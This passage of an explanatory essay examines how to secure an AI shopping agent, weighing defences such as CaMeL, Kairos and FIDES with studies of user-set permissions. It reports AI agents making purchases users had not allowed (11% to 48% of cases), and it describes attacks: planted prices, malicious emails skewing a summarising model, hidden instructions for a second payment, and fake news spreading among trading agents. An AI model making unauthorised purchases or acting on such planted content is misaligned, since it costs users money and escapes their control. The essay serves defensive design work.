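The choice between CaMeL's 0.2% and Kairos's 2.7% should depend on how much the firm could lose in a successful attack. If the payment software limits each loss to $500, Dana may reasonably accept a few more successful attacks for an agent that completes twice as many tasks. Losses from a leak of the firm's card number have no such limit, so it makes sense for the agent never to disclose it.

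### False prices from permitted sources

Labels record where a value came from, so they can't reveal an incorrect value from a permitted source. Suppose the known shop's page lists a lamp at $38 but the shop charges $45. The page is a permitted source of prices, the shop is a permitted recipient of money, and the $1,800 total for 40 lamps is within Dana's budget. If the agent pays on delivery, it stays within every limit in the table, and Dana pays $280 more than she expected. A digital signature on the page wouldn't reveal the error.

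The quarantined model can also introduce errors. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious email could make it return an empty summary, and an email could also make it report the wrong price. The accountant would receive a false figure even though every step in FIDES had worked as intended. Kairos has a related weakness because it identifies trusted values by comparing text. If a hidden instruction asks for a second payment to the known shop, the account number will already count as trusted.

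Hiding untrusted text can deprive the agent of evidence. In one banking task, FIDES had to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The planner saw the amounts and dates but not the descriptions, which were untrusted. It changed the password because one amount was high, without looking at what the payment was for. The change broke no policy, and the benchmark counted it as a success, but an innocent payment could have led to the same decision.

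Secrecy labels have a gap too, because an agent can reveal protected data through its behaviour. Costa and colleagues guarantee only that protected data doesn't travel directly to the wrong recipient. A seller who never receives Dana's ceiling could still estimate it by raising the price until the agent refuses.

The agent therefore has to judge credibility separately. It can compare the shop's listed price with the price at checkout, and compare both with another shop's. Shimizu and colleagues tested a simple check in which a second model read the product information before each purchase and asked the user to confirm if that information didn't settle the user's concern. The check stopped every purchase based on missing or contradictory information. With the most permissive instructions, it asked for confirmation 181 times, compared with 657 times for a policy of always asking. It could notice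 missing facts, but it couldn't detect a convincing lie because it read only the product information it was given.

Asking more agents doesn't help much if they all rely on the same false report. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) tested this with trading agents that read invented news. In a system where agents reported to a central agent, a false story reached an intermediate agent in every run but achieved the attacker's aim in at most 9% of runs. When the agents debated as equals, they turned the same story into an apparent consensus. In another test, a false claim always worked when it named a source and never worked once the researchers removed the source. The paper recommends a loss limit outside the model, so that one unverified item can change only a small part of the portfolio. Dana's caps similarly limit the loss from a false price, but they don't correct the agent's false belief.

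### Whether three settings are too many to maintain

The table has five rows, but a real office might deal with two hundred sellers, and nobody will write that many rows and keep them up to date. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (2026) provides some evidence for this worry. Wang, Li and Tian surveyed 21 agent products, and none let users label data by how far they trusted it, although eight research papers had proposed such labels. Wang and colleagues believe most users don't naturally think about where data comes from in this way.

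The same survey found that 16 of the products let users limit what the agent can access, 15 ask for approval while the agent works and 14 accept written policies. So people already maintain settings for authority and exposure, even if the products don't use those words. Dana could state her settings in ordinary terms, such as "Tom may choose the office" or "never prepay a new shop more than $500", and the software could turn them into labels.

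Most of the two hundred sellers can share a row, so Dana needs one set of limits for unknown sellers, one for known shops, and a few exceptions. She doesn't need to maintain credibility by hand, because the agent can update it from quotes, invoices and deliveries. She mainly still has to decide which colleagues may change what, and that list is usually short.

Fewer rules are also safer. *SPA* (2026) points out that detailed policies for individual tools can express more than simple labels, but that security then depends on each policy being correct and complete. A separate rule for every seller would create the same problem.

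Software could suggest some of the settings. Shimizu and colleagues asked fifteen people to act as shoppers and decide in each case whether an agent should buy, ask first or not buy. They disagreed a lot, so a single default won't suit everyone. Even when the product was suitable, returnable, normally priced and well described, 37 of 63 answers withheld permission to buy automatically. After 30 to 40 of a person's own answers, a simple statistical model correctly predicted about 79% of their other decisions on automatic purchases. That is good enough to propose a limit for Dana to confirm, but not to grant permission on her behalf. The model also needs answers about the same kind of purchase. When the researchers trained it on one person's answers about clothes and tested it on hotels, or the reverse, it was right in only about a third of cases.

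Once Dana has confirmed the settings, software should enforce them. When Shimizu and colleagues turned each person's answers into a short written policy and added it to the agent's instructions, all sixteen models made fewer unauthorised purchases. However, the best model still made a purchase in 11% of the cases where the person hadn't allowed it, and the worst did so in 48%.

The settings also need to narrow again when a task ends. Wang and colleagues describe how people who tire of approval requests click "always allow", which permanently widens what an agent may do, and none of the products they surveyed has a systematic way to reverse this. Expiry dates are a partial remedy. If Tom's permission ends on Friday and the branch still needs him to choose the office next week, Dana has to renew it, which takes her a few seconds. If she forgets, the agent asks her about his next request.
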